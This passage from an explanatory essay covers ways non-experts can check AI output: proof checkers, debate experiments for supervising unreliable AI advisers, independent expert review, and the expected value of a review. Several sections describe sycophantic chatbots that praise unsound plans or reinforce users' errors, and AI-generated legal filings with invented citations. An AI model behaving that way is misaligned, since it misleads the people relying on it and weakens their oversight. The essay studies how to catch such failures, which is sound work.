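In mathematics, a program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Someone first has to write the theorem and the proof in a formal language, such as Lean. The checker applies the same rules however confident the author sounds and whether the author is a person or an AI.

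Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company announced in October 2026. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and few people could check a proof of that length by reading it. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced the computer-checked version in 24 days. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

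A proof checker can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers, so a formal theorem about the difference between two quantities may not mean what a reader assumes. An author may also include assumptions that cannot all be true, in which case the checker will accept a proof of any statement.

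Someone whose chatbot has produced a formal proof of a new theorem still needs a mathematician, but the mathematician only has to study the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. The same applies to proofs about software. A proof might show that a migration program never loses a record as long as every customer has a different number. If two customers share a number, the proof doesn't rule out losing their records.

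### Opposed arguments before lay judges

Where no test or proof is available, a non-specialist can judge what researchers call a debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers. Each adviser defends an assigned side, so an adviser's support for an answer is not evidence that it is right. The judge may instead learn from seeing which arguments withstand the other side's criticism. Goldman thought novices could learn from disputes between experts for the same reason. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

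In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about short stories the judges had not read. The debaters, many of them from a university debate team, had the full text and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the two methods did not differ.

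The following year, Khan and colleagues (2024) got better results with stronger AI debaters on a similar task. Their paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate worked better than a single AI adviser. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), human judges in that experiment were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. In tests with an AI judge, making the debaters more persuasive improved the judge's accuracy, while making a single adviser more persuasive reduced it. Khan and colleagues warn that the method depended on verified quotations, because without them a debater arguing for the wrong answer could have invented a different story.

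Two later experiments used questions about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, with AI advisers that cited reference sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used unfamiliar scientific and technological topics and gave the debaters no hidden source text to quote. The table gives the judges' accuracy, with their accuracy beforehand in brackets where the researchers measured it.

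| Experiment | Debaters | After a debate | After a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70.1% (63.2%) | 60.0% (61.4%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6% (41.3%) | 48.8% (51.3%) |

Judges were about ten points more accurate with debate in each experiment. Their final accuracy was lower where they had less verified evidence, although the experiments also differed in many other ways. Carro and colleagues' 16-point improvement is less impressive than it looks because their judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. Their final score of 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing, given about 100 people in each condition.

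Debate also helped calibration. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The single adviser did the most harm when it opposed people who were right, since only 49.3% of them kept their answer. When the adviser supported people in a mistake, as a sycophantic chatbot would, 81% of them stayed wrong.

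These comparisons overstate the benefit of debate, because a single adviser who is wrong half the time is less reliable than most chatbots. Carro and colleagues note that in earlier studies where the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly. They also found that combining several people's votes after a debate, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the debate after reading it did not improve accuracy.

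The manager may not need a full debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit of debate on code and logic problems, though the judges were AIs. The critique helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. If the critique is that the plan will lose records with missing postcodes, the manager can include some of those records in the trial and check whether they are lost.

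### Specialist review

A database engineer can find faults that the manager would not know to test for. Track record and independence matter most here among Goldman's sources of evidence about experts, so the manager should look for someone whose past migrations worked and who will not earn more if this one goes ahead. She should also ask where the plan could lose records, because people, like chatbots, tend to be polite when asked for a general opinion.

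The engineer should form a judgement before seeing the chatbot's verdict. In the mammogram study, wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a way to keep the judgements separate. A person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer becomes the decision, and if they disagree, a second person decides without AI advice.

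The researchers simulated this method using more than 41,000 existing human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting fake videos. The method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice. Much of the gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who received the advice changed to the AI's answer in only 34% of these cases, while an independent second person agreed with the AI in 71%. The method did 11.9 points worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong, but the AI was wrong in only 23% of cases.

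This method suits an AI that can tell good cases from bad ones. Suppose a chatbot praises every plan, and two engineers are each right 90% of the time, independently. An unsound plan goes ahead if the first engineer misses the problem (10%). It also goes ahead if the first engineer finds the problem but the second, called in because the chatbot's praise conflicts with the first engineer's verdict, misses it (90% × 10% = 9%). The total is 19%, almost twice the 10% that a single engineer would let through. The manager should therefore not count the chatbot's praise as a vote.

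The second person's skill also matters. For the least accurate third of participants, a highly skilled tiebreaker improved results by 17 points over AI advice, while a tiebreaker from the least accurate third lowered results by about a point. A company with one excellent engineer can reserve that engineer for disputed cases.

### What a review is worth

Suppose an investor can put 100 into a plan that a chatbot has praised. If the plan is sound, she gains 200, and if it is unsound, she loses the 100. She breaks even if the chance that it is sound is one in three. In the earlier example, someone who underestimated how readily the chatbot praises bad plans put that chance at 54%, so this investor expects to gain about 63 and goes ahead. The real chance is 19 in 87, or about 22%, and her expected result is

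(19 × 200 − 68 × 100) / 87 = −34.

Now suppose she first asks a reviewer who is right about 90% of sound plans and 90% of unsound ones, and invests only if the reviewer approves. Out of 87 praised plans, the reviewer approves 17.1 of the sound ones and 6.8 of the unsound ones, so her expected result is

(17.1 × 200 − 6.8 × 100) / 87 = 31.

Before the fee, the review is therefore worth about 31 to someone who would otherwise have stayed out and about 66 to someone who would have invested anyway. Investing in an approved plan is still risky, because 28% of approved plans are unsound.

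A less accurate reviewer is worth much less.

| How often the reviewer is right | Expected result before the fee |
|---|---|
| 90% | 31 |
| 80% | 19 |
| 70% | 7 |
| 60% | −5 |

If the reviewer is right less than about 64% of the time, following their advice is worse than not investing. If seeing the chatbot's praise makes the 90% reviewer catch only 60% of unsound plans, while still approving 90% of sound ones, the expected result falls from 31 to 8. Adding a second independent reviewer who is also right 90% of the time, and investing only if both approve, would raise the original 31 by only about 3.

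Too much praise can make an investor ignore a reliable review. If she asks the chatbot twice and counts its praise both times as evidence, she will think the plan has an 85% chance of being sound. A rejection from a reviewer who is right 90% of the time would lower that to 39%. She would still invest, because that is above her threshold of one in three. She should decide before the review what she will do if the reviewer rejects the plan.

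### Costs, rules and mistakes by experts

Specialists are expensive, so a review is not worth buying for every decision. If the stake in the example were $100, even a perfect review would be worth less than an hour of most engineers' time. For small, reversible decisions, trying the plan may be the cheapest check.

Courts have given professionals a stronger reason to check AI output. Blanchard and colleagues describe judges in several jurisdictions penalising lawyers for submitting AI-generated filings with invented citations, which the judges treated as failures to verify rather than as excusable errors by a tool. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on its website. These rulings make the consequences of unchecked mistakes more serious, but they do not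 show how much checking improves decisions.

Rules that require a person to approve an AI's output may not be enough. Berger and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight of AI in high-stakes uses. A company could appoint someone who sees the AI's recommendation and then accepts or rejects it, but this arrangement did worse in their comparison. A rule that also required the person to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's would preserve more independence.

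Experts also make mistakes, and AI can help correct them. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who had answered first could revise their answers after seeing the AI's response. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. An engineer could also be wrong to reject the manager's plan, and a chatbot might correctly say so. The manager can't settle the disagreement by deciding who sounds more convincing, but she can ask the engineer which records the plan would lose and look for them after a trial run.
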